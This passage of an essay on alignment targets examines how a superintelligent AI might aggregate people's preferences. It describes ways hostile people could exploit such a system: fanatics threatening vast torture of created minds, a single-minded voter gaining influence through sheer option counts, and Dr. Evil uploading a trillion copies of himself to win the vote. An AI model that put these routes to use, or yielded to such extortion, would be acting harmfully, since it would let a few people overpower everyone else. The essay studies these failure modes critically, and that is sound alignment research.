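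That result requires an AI that really could torment 10²⁴ minds per heretic, or about 8 × 10³³ in all. The delegates know what the AI can do, so an impossible threat wouldn't influence them. The compromise uses only a billionth of that capacity. If the AI could torment fewer minds, the lesser punishment would have to shrink in proportion, unless the maximum punishment were worse for each mind.

### A threat without a cheat

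The fanatics' delegates aren't bluffing. The AI needn't wish anyone harm, since it only adopts the option with the most votes. Its power to create minds has made more outcomes possible, and the parliament measures every loss against the worst outcome that some participant would choose.

A medieval inquisitor who wanted a heretic to suffer as much as possible was limited to what a torturer could do. Someone with the same wish in a parliament run by a superintelligence would be asking for something far worse. He wouldn't have to imagine it himself, because "as much as possible" leaves the details to the AI. His bargaining power would therefore rise with the AI's abilities, even though he wanted nothing new and had no more delegates than before.

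In the comments, Cederborg offers a variant for readers who doubt that the heretics would accept the lesser punishment. Half of the heretics are mild and would convert as part of a deal, and half are severe and would not. The fanatics offer to spare the mild heretics if they convert and vote to punish the severe ones. The deal also limits which kinds of minds the AI may create and torture to hurt the severe heretics. A mild heretic who agrees escapes punishment and protects beings whom the AI would otherwise have created and hurt.

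If the heretics split evenly, the fanatics' eight votes would decide the result. This version is easier to believe in one respect, because the mild heretics have to accept something terrible only for other people. If Ana is mild and her brother is severe, his punishment is also a loss to her, and her delegate must compare it with the threat in the usual way. The variant works best on people who care a great deal about themselves and their own circle but little about everyone else.

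### Whether concern keeps pace with numbers

Most people are less consistent about numbers than Ana has been so far. They may respond barely more strongly to a disaster with a million victims than to one with a thousand, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. If Ana's concern grows more slowly than the number of minds, the fanatics need a bigger threat to make her delegate accept 10¹⁵ tormented minds. The table shows how much bigger, assuming that each mind receives the same treatment in both punishments.

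| How Ana's concern grows | Minds in the threat if one person in a billion is a fanatic | Minds in the threat if 1% are fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many minds matter twice as much | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁷ |
| Four times as many minds matter twice as much | 10³³ | 10¹⁹ |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | 1 followed by 15 billion zeros | 1 followed by 1,500 zeros |

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no AI could carry out the threats in the last row just by creating more minds. Ana's concern in that row grows without limit, but so slowly that she is safe from this particular threat. In the middle row, four times as many minds matter only twice as much to her, and the threat might still be possible.

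In the comments, Cederborg defends the example without relying on numbers. He points out that the lesser punishment contains only horrors the heretic can understand, while the maximum punishment has no such limit. The delegate who compares them is an idealised version of the person and can understand both. He likens this to a war between two equally clever AIs, one of which may use only strategies a human could follow. He would bet on the other, even if it started with far fewer tanks.

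The analogy holds only if cleverness can always find a way to win. In a war there is an opponent to outwit, but how bad an outcome is for Ana depends on her own utility function. If nothing could be a billion times worse for her than the lesser punishment, no amount of cleverness will find something that is. Cederborg grants that the deal would fail for people to whom the lesser punishment is already close to the worst possible outcome, but he doesn't think it reasonable to describe people that way.

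The delegates represent people as they would be after extrapolation, with more knowledge and more time to reflect, so they may not share the scope insensitivity of people today. Ana may respond weakly to large numbers only because she can't picture them. If extrapolation corrected this mistake, she might care in proportion to the number of victims, and she would then be easier to exploit because the fanatics would need a much smaller threat. But she might instead decide after reflection that the billionth victim matters less to her than the first, and her delegate would have to respect that.

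A related worry is that the example is a Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts a concession by pointing to a tiny chance of an enormous harm. Cederborg rejects the label when one person in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is a fanatic. He explains that by a "tiny number" of fanatics he did not mean a negligible one. He is right that a 1% chance of disaster is an ordinary risk. Acting on a one-in-a-billion chance is harder to defend, so the illustration with eight fanatics is closer to a mugging than his own example. A delegate that ignored every chance below one in a million would refuse the eight fanatics' offer but would still negotiate with fanatics who made up 1% of the population.

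### A ceiling on concern

The most direct reply to the thought experiment is that Ana's concern for created minds might have a ceiling, however many there are and however much they suffer. Let the loss from the proposed compromise be 1, and let *B* be the greatest loss that the suffering of created minds could ever cause her. No threat involving such minds can be worse than *B*, so her delegate can accept only if

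1 ≤ *e* × *B*

The threat therefore fails whenever *B* is below 1/*e*. If one person in a billion is a fanatic, the threat can work only if the worst case is at least a billion times as bad for Ana as the compromise. If 1% are fanatics, the worst case has to be only a hundred times as bad.

Suppose that *n* tormented minds count for *n* ÷ (*n* + 1,000,000) of the greatest possible loss. A million minds then bring Ana's loss to half its ceiling, and 10¹⁵ bring it almost to the ceiling. Her delegate refuses the lesser punishment because hardly anything could be worse for her. Eight fanatics couldn't get the delegate to accept even one tormented mind. Fanatics who made up 1% of humanity could still get about 10,000 tormented minds for each heretic, so the ceiling makes the compromise far smaller but still harmful.

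The ceiling has a serious ethical drawback, because once things are bad enough, Ana hardly cares whether they get worse. Suppose a trillion minds are suffering and someone could rescue half of them. On Ana's formula, this rescue matters about 500,000 times less than rescuing a million minds when nobody else is suffering. Her indifference makes her useless to the fanatics as a target, but it would also make her a poor guardian of those minds if their fate were up to her.

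A limit on how much concern can grow with the number of minds would also be insufficient. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post on bounded utility functions, agrees with a commenter that such a limit doesn't restrict how much can be at stake within one mind. Someone with this limit might ignore an offer to create ever more happy copies of Alice but still give in to an offer involving a single mind with boundless happiness. In Cederborg's example, the AI could respond to the limit by making a few minds suffer for longer or more intensely. Only a limit on the total loss would block every version of the threat.

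If Ana's concern really does level off, the delegate only has to report that. But if it doesn't, and the designers impose a ceiling to protect her from the fanatics' threats, the delegate no longer represents her perfectly, because the designers have decided on her behalf that very large amounts of suffering matter less than she thinks. The same ceiling could also limit how much her concern for animals or future generations counts.

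### Whether there would be anyone to suffer

The lesser punishment would be much weaker if the created minds couldn't feel anything. An idealised Ana who knew this might not care what happened to them, and the fanatics would have little reason to want the punishment. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have questioned whether running the right program is enough for a mind. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively take the opposite view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They hold that a mind's material doesn't matter if the right computation takes place, so sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious, and some AIs built quite differently from brains could be too.

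If Bostrom and Shulman are right, creating experience in bulk is fairly straightforward. They propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, and that running it faster packs the same experience into less time. A mind that ran a billion times faster than a human brain would get through 10¹⁵ subjective years in a million calendar years. But they also think that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation, so the AI can't reach 10²⁴ by counting trivial programs.

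Rejecting machine consciousness would not rule out the example. A sufficiently powerful AI might grow biological brains instead, which would be slower and take far more material for each year of experience. This would weaken the fanatics' threat and shrink the compromise they could obtain. The view that identical copies add nothing would also make little difference, since the AI could vary the minds slightly.

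A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests, without much confidence, that suffering introduced as part of a deal would do less damage if the minds were designed for their own welfare. In evolved creatures, the worst suffering seems to outweigh the greatest happiness, but minds designed this way might be capable of both to about the same degree. That could be true of minds built by a society that wants them to be happy. In the lesser punishment, though, the AI builds minds to horrify Ana, so it would have strong reason to give them a greater capacity for suffering.

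Another commenter suggests that nobody should have to exist in an outcome without consenting to it, so that suicide is always possible. Under this proposal, people could also have all knowledge of themselves deleted from others' minds. Cederborg replies that this would prevent some bad outcomes but not the lesser punishment. The fanatics want all heretics punished on principle, so it makes no difference whether they remember any particular one. The AI could even carry out the lesser punishment after the original heretics were gone.

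His reply works against the deletion of memories, but it is less convincing about consent. If the created minds may also refuse to exist, they can leave as soon as the torture starts, and the 10¹⁵ years never happen. The obvious way around this would be to design minds that consent to their own torment. Bostrom and Shulman worry about such engineered consent and advise against creating minds whose lives would probably be wretched, even if those minds would welcome existing. A consent rule would therefore need a further rule about which minds the AI may design.

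### Whether any fanatics would remain

Nobody knows whether real people would still want such punishments after extrapolation. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg notes that the idea that "heretics deserve eternal torture in hell" has recurred throughout human history. He concludes that a person who sincerely tries to do good, and succeeds, can be very dangerous to other people. But the many people who have held such views had limited knowledge and faced plenty of social pressure, so we can't tell from this history what they would have wanted if they had known more.

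Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A fanatic who believes God demands the punishment might also lose his reason for wanting it if he learned there was no such demand. But learning more can't help with someone like Jeff, the activist who cares most about moral purity and would still want to punish people once he knew all the facts.

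One commenter guesses that no such people exist, because anyone who advocates eternal torture is confused and would drop the idea on reflection. Cederborg answers that the problem would remain even if nobody were religious. The parliament would still give the most extra influence to the people most determined to hurt others, who might be secular sadists, provided that their determination survived reflection. Even if extrapolation changed the typical fanatic's mind, the negotiation would still depend on the few people who kept wanting to hurt others.

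If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of remaining hostile, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.03%. If each person's chance were one in 100 billion, it would be about 92%. These chances would probably not be independent, since the same procedure would extrapolate everyone, and an argument that persuaded one fanatic might persuade them all. But a single remaining fanatic who preferred a deal to the lottery could obtain the lesser punishment with a threat only eight times as large as the one that eight fanatics needed.

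## Adding up rescaled preferences

A hostile minority gains influence in the parliament because everyone else bargains under the threat of a lottery. An AI could avoid both the lottery and the bargaining by rescaling each participant's utility function by a fixed rule, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total. Threats would be pointless because the AI would never carry out an option with a low total. But such an option can still change the result, because the rescaling depends on which options exist.

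### Rules for rescaling

The simplest rule, range normalisation, sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. If *u*(*x*) is Ana's utility for option *x*, her rescaled utility is

[*u*(*x*) − *u*(worst)] ÷ [*u*(best) − *u*(worst)]

Multiplying all of Ana's numbers by ten scales the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the result doesn't depend on her arbitrary unit. It doesn't depend on her arbitrary zero either.

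Variance normalisation takes every option into account instead of only the best and worst. Each option needs a weight *p*(*x*), and the weights add up to 1. Let *m* be Ana's average utility, using those weights. Her variance is the weighted average of the squared distances from *m*:

*σ*² = sum over all options of *p*(*x*) × [*u*(*x*) − *m*]²

Her rescaled utility is [*u*(*x*) − *m*] ÷ *σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely her utilities are spread. Suppose she rates four equally weighted options at 0, 0, 10 and 10. Her standard deviation is 5, so the rescaled gap between a good option and a bad one is 2. If she rates them at 0, 0, 0 and 10, her standard deviation falls to about 4.3 and the rescaled gap grows to about 2.3. Variance normalisation gives slightly more say to someone who likes only one option in four than to someone who likes two.

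*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares these rules with four others. Max-mean normalisation equalises the distance between the average option and the best one across participants, while mean-min equalises the distance between the worst option and the average. The other two measure spread, as variance does. Mean absolute difference is the average gap between two options drawn at random, and MADAM, the "mean absolute deviation around the median", is the average distance from the middle-ranked option.

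### What it means to have an equal say

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli brought up mean-min and max-mean to argue that range normalisation is arbitrary. If one may equalise the best and worst options, one could just as well equalise the best and the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer with the principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which someone has equal confidence should have equal influence over that person's decisions. Likewise, people whose preferences count equally should have equal influence.

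Max-mean and mean-min both fail this test. If one participant finds nearly every option excellent and a few dreadful, and another has the exact reverse preferences, max-mean gives far more influence to the first, and mean-min gives far more to the second.

The case against range normalisation uses the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. Her utilitarianism ranges from ten billion lives of agony at worst to ten billion happy lives at best. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The ban sorts nearly all options into permissible and forbidden, so range normalisation makes this one lie as bad as going from the best of those outcomes to the worst. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban were only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation reduces the ban's influence,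 because a theory that divides options into two large groups has a high variance relative to its range.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two mathematical arguments. A participant who rates every option the same has no influence on the total, so they propose to measure a participant's say by how far their ratings are from complete indifference. With two options, we can plot each participant's ratings as a point on a graph. Indifferent participants lie on the diagonal line where the two ratings are equal. Someone who rates the options at −4 and 1 is about 3.5 from this line, while someone who rates them at 3 and 4 is only about 0.7 from it. Giving them equal say therefore means multiplying the second person's ratings by five relative to the first's.

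The same construction works for any number of options. Straight-line distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising it is the same as equalising variance. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules, such as MADAM if we add up the differences on every option, or range normalisation if we count only the largest difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

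Their other argument uses voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election when nobody knows how the others will vote. They imagine adding a tiny amount of weight to one participant and ask how likely this is to change the decision. Equalising that probability across participants leads to mean absolute difference. But participants presumably care how much they gain from changing a decision, not only how often they change one. Variance normalisation equalises the probability multiplied by the size of the gain. It is the only rule that both arguments can support, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it.

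They disagree about whether equal say has anything to do with how moral theories really compare. One objection to giving theories equal say is that nobody can be unfair to a theory, but this has less force when the participants are people. Even if a utility monster really did care a billion times as much as anyone else, a group might think it fair to scale down its preferences.

### Where the weights come from

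Variance depends on how much weight each option has, and the weights are hard to choose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting each option by the probability that a person would give to facing it before learning anything about the world. If the weights came from the person's current beliefs instead, the comparison between two theories would change whenever the person learned something.

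They also prefer to rescale across all the decisions someone might face, rather than separately for each decision. If a decision has only two options, every rescaling rule gives each participant the same gap between the two, so the method only counts how many participants prefer each option. Its choices can then form cycles, as majority votes can. Rescaling separately also can't reflect that some decisions matter more to one participant than to another. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant.

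When the participants are people, they may start with different probabilities, so someone has to choose one set for everybody. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining people's preferences coherently requires a shared set of probabilities anyway. But the choice also affects how much influence each person has. An option that one participant cares about could have a weight of one in a hundred or one in a billion, and that participant's preferences don't determine which.

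### Bob and his one option

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg describes Bob, who values exactly one option and is indifferent between all the others. Let Bob's favourite be worth 1 to him and everything else 0, and suppose there are *N* equally weighted options. His average is 1/*N*, and his variance is (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). After variance normalisation, the gap between his favourite and any other option is

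1 ÷ √[(1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*)] = *N* ÷ √(*N* − 1)

which is about √*N* when *N* is large. Someone who finds half the options good and half bad has a standard deviation of 1/2, so their gap is 2 however many options there are.

If eight billion people of that kind agree that Bob's favourite is bad and some other option is good, their combined gap is 16 billion. Bob outvotes them if √*N* is larger than that, which takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. His favourite then has the highest total without any threat or deal, even if it is an AI that torments everyone else.

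The other measures of spread give Bob even more influence:

| Rule | Gap for Bob, who values one option | Gap for someone who dreads one option | Gap for someone who likes half the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | about 1 | *N* | 2 |
| Mean-min | *N* | about 1 | 2 |
| Variance | about √*N* | about √*N* | 2 |
| Mean absolute difference | about *N*/2 | about *N*/2 | 2 |
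| MADAM | *N* | *N* | 2 |

Under MADAM, Bob needs only about 16 billion options to outvote everyone else. Range normalisation keeps his gap at 1 no matter how many options there are, and he loses by eight billion to one.

Bob's influence follows from the equal-say argument. The voting-power proof assumes that nobody knows which options the other participants prefer. Bob cares about only one option in *N*, so a random change in the decision would hardly ever matter to him. Variance normalisation compensates by giving him an enormous say whenever his option is at stake. This makes his say equal on average, over all the ways everyone else's preferences might have turned out. But the AI chooses knowing what everyone wants, and Bob's option is available, so his lack of influence in many hypothetical cases does little for the eight billion other people.

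### Where 10²⁰ options come from

Bob would be harmless in an ordinary election, which has only a handful of candidates. An AI choosing its own successor has far more options, because each possible design counts separately. Just 68 independent yes-or-no design choices give 2⁶⁸ possible designs, or about 3 × 10²⁰, which is already enough for Bob to do harm. Modern AI systems contain billions of adjustable numbers. A design counts as an option if the AI could build it, even if the AI never builds or lists it.

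The power to create minds adds many more options. If the AI could decide separately whether to create each of 100 kinds of mind, it would have about 10³⁰ combinations to choose from. Bob might not care about any of them, but they would still increase *N* and therefore his influence.

Real people are rarely as single-minded as Bob. Someone who wants a particular kind of future would probably be happy with many designs that lead to it. If a person likes a small share *f* of the options, and likes them all equally, the gap is about 1/√*f*. A person who likes one design in a million has a gap of 1,000 and can outvote almost 500 people who like half of them. This problem is milder than in Bob's case and more believable. Variance normalisation gives extra say to people with unusual tastes, whether or not they feel strongly about them.

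The same arithmetic can protect the majority. Suppose only one design in a million torments people, and everyone except Bob regards all the other designs as equally good. Because the designs they dread are so rare, each of the eight billion now has a gap of about 1,000 instead of 2. Bob then needs around 6.4 × 10²⁵ options to outvote them, but 18 more yes-or-no choices in the design would supply that many.

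### An option that nobody wants

Range normalisation solves the problem Bob poses but has its own weakness, which an invented example shows. An AI is deciding what to do with a piece of land. Ana most wants a wildlife reserve but would be nearly as happy with a park. Ben most wants a car park but likes the park reasonably well. If each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 10, the park has the highest total.

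Then the AI becomes able to create minds. It could now keep the park and create a million suffering minds. Ana gives this option −1 for each mind, on the same scale as her other numbers. Ben doesn't care about created minds, so he rates it the same as the ordinary park.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Rescaled total before | Rescaled total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Park | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | about 1.6 |
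| Car park | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | about 2.0 |
| Park with a million suffering minds | −1,000,000 | 6 | – | 0.6 |

Before the new option appeared, the difference between the park and the car park was worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben. Ana's range has now grown from 10 to 1,000,010, so the same difference is worth only 0.000009 to her. Ben's range hasn't changed, so the difference is still worth 0.4 to him, and the car park wins. It would take more than 40,000 people like Ana to outvote him. Thirteen minds, rather than a million, would be enough to change the decision.

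In this example, a horror weakens Ana's position merely by being possible, even though nobody is hostile. In the parliament, it does so only if some delegate would vote for it. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, noticed that range normalisation similarly gives overwhelming weight to moral theories that don't count any outcome as bad. Armstrong worries that taking the worst outcome into account makes a utility function vulnerable to extortion.

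Ana cares very little about the park compared with how much she cares about the million minds. It doesn't follow that she cares less about the park than Ben cares about parking, which is the comparison the AI has to make.

A simple sum on a fixed common scale would have the opposite problem of making Ana extremely powerful whenever the created minds were at stake. If the original numbers in the table already measured how much Ana and Ben care, the new option wouldn't affect the choice between the park and the car park, which matters 9 to Ana and 4 to Ben. But if building the car park required creating the million suffering minds, Ana would outvote about 250,000 people like Ben. Under range normalisation, she couldn't outvote even three of them. Her objection to the minds would count for at most 1, while the three would gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, so the AI would build the car park and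 create the minds.

Variance normalisation doesn't help Ana if all four options have equal weight, because the created minds then raise her standard deviation to about 433,000 and the park again counts for almost nothing. It does help if horrors have very little weight. At one part in a trillion, the new option would raise her standard deviation only from about 4.5 to 4.6. Range normalisation, by contrast, counts an option in full no matter how unlikely anyone is to face it.

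A more direct fix would be to ignore options that nobody has a reason to choose. Adding the suffering minds makes the park much worse for Ana and no better for Ben, so the ordinary park dominates that option. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or removing dominated options can change the result under range normalisation, a point Arrow made in 1951. It proposes a measure of inefficiency whose scale depends only on the undominated options. If we rescaled Ana's and Ben's utilities in the same way, Ana's range would stay at 10 and the park would win.

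This repair would stop working if a single participant wanted the minds to suffer. Sid, a sadist, might like the park with a million suffering minds best, so no other option would dominate it. That option would then count towards everyone's range, and Ana would lose the park again. The same would happen without a sadist if Ben slightly preferred that option because the suffering minds trimmed the hedges.

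### What no rescaling rule can avoid

Armstrong calls a normalisation reasonable if no single participant always gets their way and it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. He reports that no reasonable normalisation is independent of irrelevant alternatives, so whether the park beats the car park can always depend on how people feel about some third option. He also reports that under any such method, some participant can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

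Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that no rule can treat all people alike, respect unanimous preferences and rank gambles consistently while also meeting two further conditions. The first is that preferences over unavailable options make no difference. The second is that removing an available option never changes the ranking of the rest. If we relax the second condition just enough, the only rule left is range normalisation over the available options, and if we relax the first instead, it is range normalisation over every possible option.

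Peitler and Schlag think that other options should matter, and they illustrate why with a case from David Pearce. Four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under plan X and 1,000 under plan Y. A fifth child is fatally ill and would live only under Y. If we know only which plan each child prefers, X wins by four to one. But if we also consider what would happen if one of the other four died instead, the extra toy is worth almost nothing to them by comparison, and Y wins.

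Comparing a toy with death makes the toy seem less important, just as comparing the park with suffering minds did to the park. But all five children have something equally terrible to lose, whereas Ana's worst outcome is far worse for her than Ben's is for him, and range normalisation treats the two as equal. The rule therefore works best among people whose worst outcomes are about equally bad for them. Created minds could make those outcomes very unequal, because someone who cares about the minds would have an immense amount to lose, while someone who doesn't would have no more to lose than before.

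Ana also has a reason to lie. If she pretended not to care about created minds, her range would shrink to 10 again and she would get her park. But the AI would then have no record that anyone objects to created minds suffering. An AI that could read her mind would prevent the lie without restoring her influence over the park. Armstrong recalls that Cotton-Barratt found variance normalisation somewhat resistant to lying when participants don't know what the others want, although Armstrong says he didn't fully understand the result.

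### Fixing the list in advance

If a new option can change how much people's preferences count, designers might draw up the list of options before they start the AI and never revise it. This would prevent anyone from adding options later to gain influence, but it would give great power to whoever draws up the list. Peitler and Schlag make this criticism of another method, in which preferences depend on a reference set chosen from outside. They write that without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by picking the set to suit it.

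If the list included everything anyone can conceive of, Ana's preferences about parks would count for almost nothing from the start, because a million suffering minds are conceivable even if nobody can create them yet. Bob would also have at least as many options as he needs.

Alternatively, the list could include only what was possible before the AI existed. Ana's range would then be 10, based on the reserve, the park and the car park, and she would keep her influence over ordinary decisions. But the suffering minds would lie far outside that range. The option that creates them would score −100,000 on her scale, so she would again outvote about 250,000 people like Ben whenever it was at stake. The old list fixes Ana's scale, as a fixed common unit would, so it brings back the problem that someone could increase her influence by creating minds for her to care about.

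A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed avoiding remote possibilities by making one extra dollar worth the same under every theory. The commenter admitted that this could give absurd results for a theory that places no value on dollars, and suggested using a small share of everything a person owns instead. The commenter later noticed a worse problem. An extra dollar is usually worth more under a theory that has had little spent on it, so equalising the value of a dollar reduces that theory's weight. The person then spends even less on it, and so on until it gets nothing. Created minds would also cause trouble, because if a dollar could rescue one of them, each dollar would be worth a great deal to Ana and the rescaling would shrink her other preferences.

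Designers could also fix the weights and leave the list open. Armstrong mentions giving simpler policies more weight. If each yes-or-no choice needed to describe Bob's option halved its weight, an option that took ten choices would give him a gap of about 32, and one that took 68 would give him a gap of about 17 billion. The weighting limits Bob's influence only if what he wants is simple to describe, and how simple it is depends on the description language, which someone would have to choose.

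Another commenter warned that opponents could exploit any method that goes through a list of possible actions, and suggested estimating the spread from a random sample. A sample of a million designs out of 10²⁰ would almost certainly miss Bob's favourite, so he would seem indifferent to everything. That would stop him from taking over, but sampling would also miss the preference of someone who dreaded one rare design for an excellent reason.

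### Counting the same option twice

Bob's influence grows with the number of options, even when the new ones are copies. Suppose there are four options, and Bob values only A, while everyone else likes C and D equally and dislikes A and B equally. Bob's gap is about 2.3 and everyone else's is 2, so two opponents are enough to defeat him. If we add 48 copies each of B and C that differ only in the colour of somebody's front door, the others still like exactly half the options, but Bob's gap rises to about 10.05, and it takes six opponents to defeat him. Armstrong shows that only range normalisation, of the rules he considers, is unaffected by such copies. He thinks it is a serious problem that variance can depend on details every participant agrees are irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

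A related problem arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to score each answer in a way that predicts their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, the standard method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen rival. Adding many copies of a weak answer makes the rival more likely to be that answer, which helps the answers that beat it most often.

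Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies can change the scores substantially. They also tested this with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of people, who valued food, art and romance differently. Descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average score at first, but those about art overtook them after the researchers added near-copies.

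To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer. If three answers sit at three corners of a square, their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a fourth answer right beside the third gives those two a combined weight of 42%, while the first two fall only to 34% and about 24%. With these weights, the scores for the Paris descriptions stayed roughly the same after the copies were added. They caution that a single artificial test doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

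*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the idea to any measure of distance. Its main example is a campaign that floods a news feed with versions of one message. If every post has the same weight, the campaign's share of the feed approaches 100% as it adds posts. The paper's weights limit what the campaign can gain from near-copies, however many it makes, so it can exceed that limit only by writing messages that really are different.

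None of these researchers was trying to rescale people's utility functions, but similar weights could be used in variance normalisation. Adding thousands of nearly identical designs would then do little to increase Bob's influence. However, Procaccia and colleagues assume that people give similar ratings to similar answers, whereas Bob wants one exact design and has no interest in the designs most like it. He could therefore still have enormous influence even if his favourite had a tiny weight. An AI that can create minds could also produce a great many options that really are different, and these weights are meant to count such options separately.

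The weights also require someone to decide which options are close together. Halpern and colleagues point out that the protection against copies holds only for the chosen measure of distance. Two successor designs might differ by a single line of code, yet only one might create a million suffering minds. If distance depends on the code, the designs are near-copies and share the weight of one option. Ben might accept that, since the minds make no difference to him, but Ana would say the two designs are very far apart.

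## Multiplying the voters

Copying an option can change how much each participant's preferences count, but copying a participant has a more direct effect because it adds a vote. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, described an extreme case of this in a short story he posted there in 2010.

### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

In 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first superintelligence. His rivals will switch theirs on in a week, and it will carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), giving every human equal weight. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run it as software, but too slowly to win the race. He then reasons that an upload of his brain would surely count as human, and so would every copy of it.

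He has room to store only a few hundred uploads. However, a trillion identical copies compress into a file hardly bigger than one. The AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. They still have nearly everything in common, and the whole trillion fits. If there are eight billion other people, their share of the weight is now

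8 billion ÷ (1 trillion + 8 billion) ≈ 0.8%

The methods in the earlier sections would not stop Dr. Evil. In a parliament, his copies would have more than 99% of the delegates and could outvote everyone else without making a deal. Range normalisation kept single-minded Bob harmless by limiting him to one unit, but rescaling doesn't limit the number of participants, and Dr. Evil has a trillion with one unit each.

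Some readers thought the plan would fail by itself. One suggested that Dr. Evil would stop being evil once his values were extrapolated. Another thought this too convenient to rely on, since he might stay evil however long he reflected. Someone else pointed out that a trillion copies who each want to rule the universe would be rivals. That is a good objection if each copy wants only to be emperor himself, but the copies would still agree on putting themselves above everybody else, and copies of a religious zealot would have no reason to quarrel. Copying oneself is therefore a better strategy for someone with a cause than for an egoist.

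The problem can also arise without anyone trying to manipulate the count. A commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches, each to examine one hypothesis, planning to merge or discard them when he has his answer. If the AI takes its count while he is still working, it has to decide whether each branch is a person. Another commenter recalled an older puzzle in which three people plan to share a pie equally. One of them could split in two before the pie is divided, collect two quarters, and merge again with half the pie.

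Wei Dai already suspected that something was seriously wrong with preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy people's preferences and give everyone's equal weight. He offered the story as further evidence, since Dr. Evil follows the equal-weight rule exactly.

### Ways to discount the copies

One suggestion in the discussion was to weigh each mind by how much it differs from the others, so that a trillion near-copies would together count for little more than one person. Similar weights stop near-copies of an answer from distorting a language model's training. But among people, this would also reduce the influence of genuine majorities. If 90 people out of 100 think alike and the other ten all differ from them and from each other, the 90 might end up with one vote in eleven. A commenter compared this to giving every political party one vote, which would make a tiny fringe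 party nearly as influential as the Democrats.

Another proposal was to weigh minds by how much computing time they will use. Copies in a compressed archive use almost none, so Dr. Evil would gain very little. But people who could afford more computers would get more say, as the commenter who proposed it admitted. Fast minds would also dominate. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) says that digital minds could run thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than human brains. At a million times human speed, 8,000 digital minds would carry as much weight as everyone now alive.

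A third idea was to count hours of unique experience. If each of Dr. Evil's copies has one minute that no other copy shares, together they have about 1.9 million years. Eight billion people with an average age of 30 have 240 billion years, so his share is less than a thousandth of 1%. But the rule would also give an 80-year-old 80 times the say of a one-year-old, which few people would accept. Anyone with fast enough computers could also produce unique experience easily. A billion copies that each lived through 240 different years would match humanity's total, and at a million times human speed this would take about two hours.

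The AI could instead consult every possible human mind, whether or not it exists. Making copies would then add nothing, because every possible copy would already be on the list. But the designers would have to define "human" precisely enough to pick out all human minds from all possible minds. If they counted every mind within a certain distance of a prototype, they could get any result they liked by choosing the prototype. If they used the average of all existing people as the prototype to avoid this, Dr. Evil's copies would shift the average.

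Finally, the AI could consult an earlier population, such as everyone alive in 2000. A critic asked why groups that had many children between 1900 and 2000 should get more weight than groups that didn't. Moving the date back to 1900 raises the same question about the century before. The critic wondered what made Dr. Evil's population growth less legitimate than earlier growth.

One answer is to count only people who were alive in 2000, since nobody can go back and add more. This would preserve whatever was unfair about history up to then, but nobody would have a reason to make more copies now. It would also help against a cruder plan noticed by another commenter, in which Dr. Evil kills everyone who disagrees with him before the count. However, the AI would have to work out what the dead would have wanted, and in 2045 nobody under 44 would have a say.

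One commenter proposed letting an extrapolated panel of moral philosophers decide how to weigh copies, and another asked who would choose the panel. A third suggested keeping the project secret until the AI had finished, but admitted that he would distrust any organisation that did this.

### Whether the copies deserve their weight

One commenter argued that the AI would be right to do what the copies wanted, because if most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, most of what matters happens to them. On this view, the problem is the state of the universe, not CEV. The commenter added that it would still be bad to let Dr. Evil make the copies, because everyone else would be worse off.

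This argument hardly applies to the story as told, since the copies are in storage and would need far more computing power before they could live separate lives. If they did live separately, it would be wrong to treat them as fakes. Still, a claim to a decent life is different from a claim to decide how eight billion other people live, and CEV uses one count for both.

The commenter called the multiplied Dr. Evil a utility monster. In Nozick's objection to utilitarianism, a utility monster gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. *how robots and monsters might break* (2015) gives the example of a monster that enjoys each cookie vastly more than we do. Maximising pleasure would then require us to give it all the cookies.

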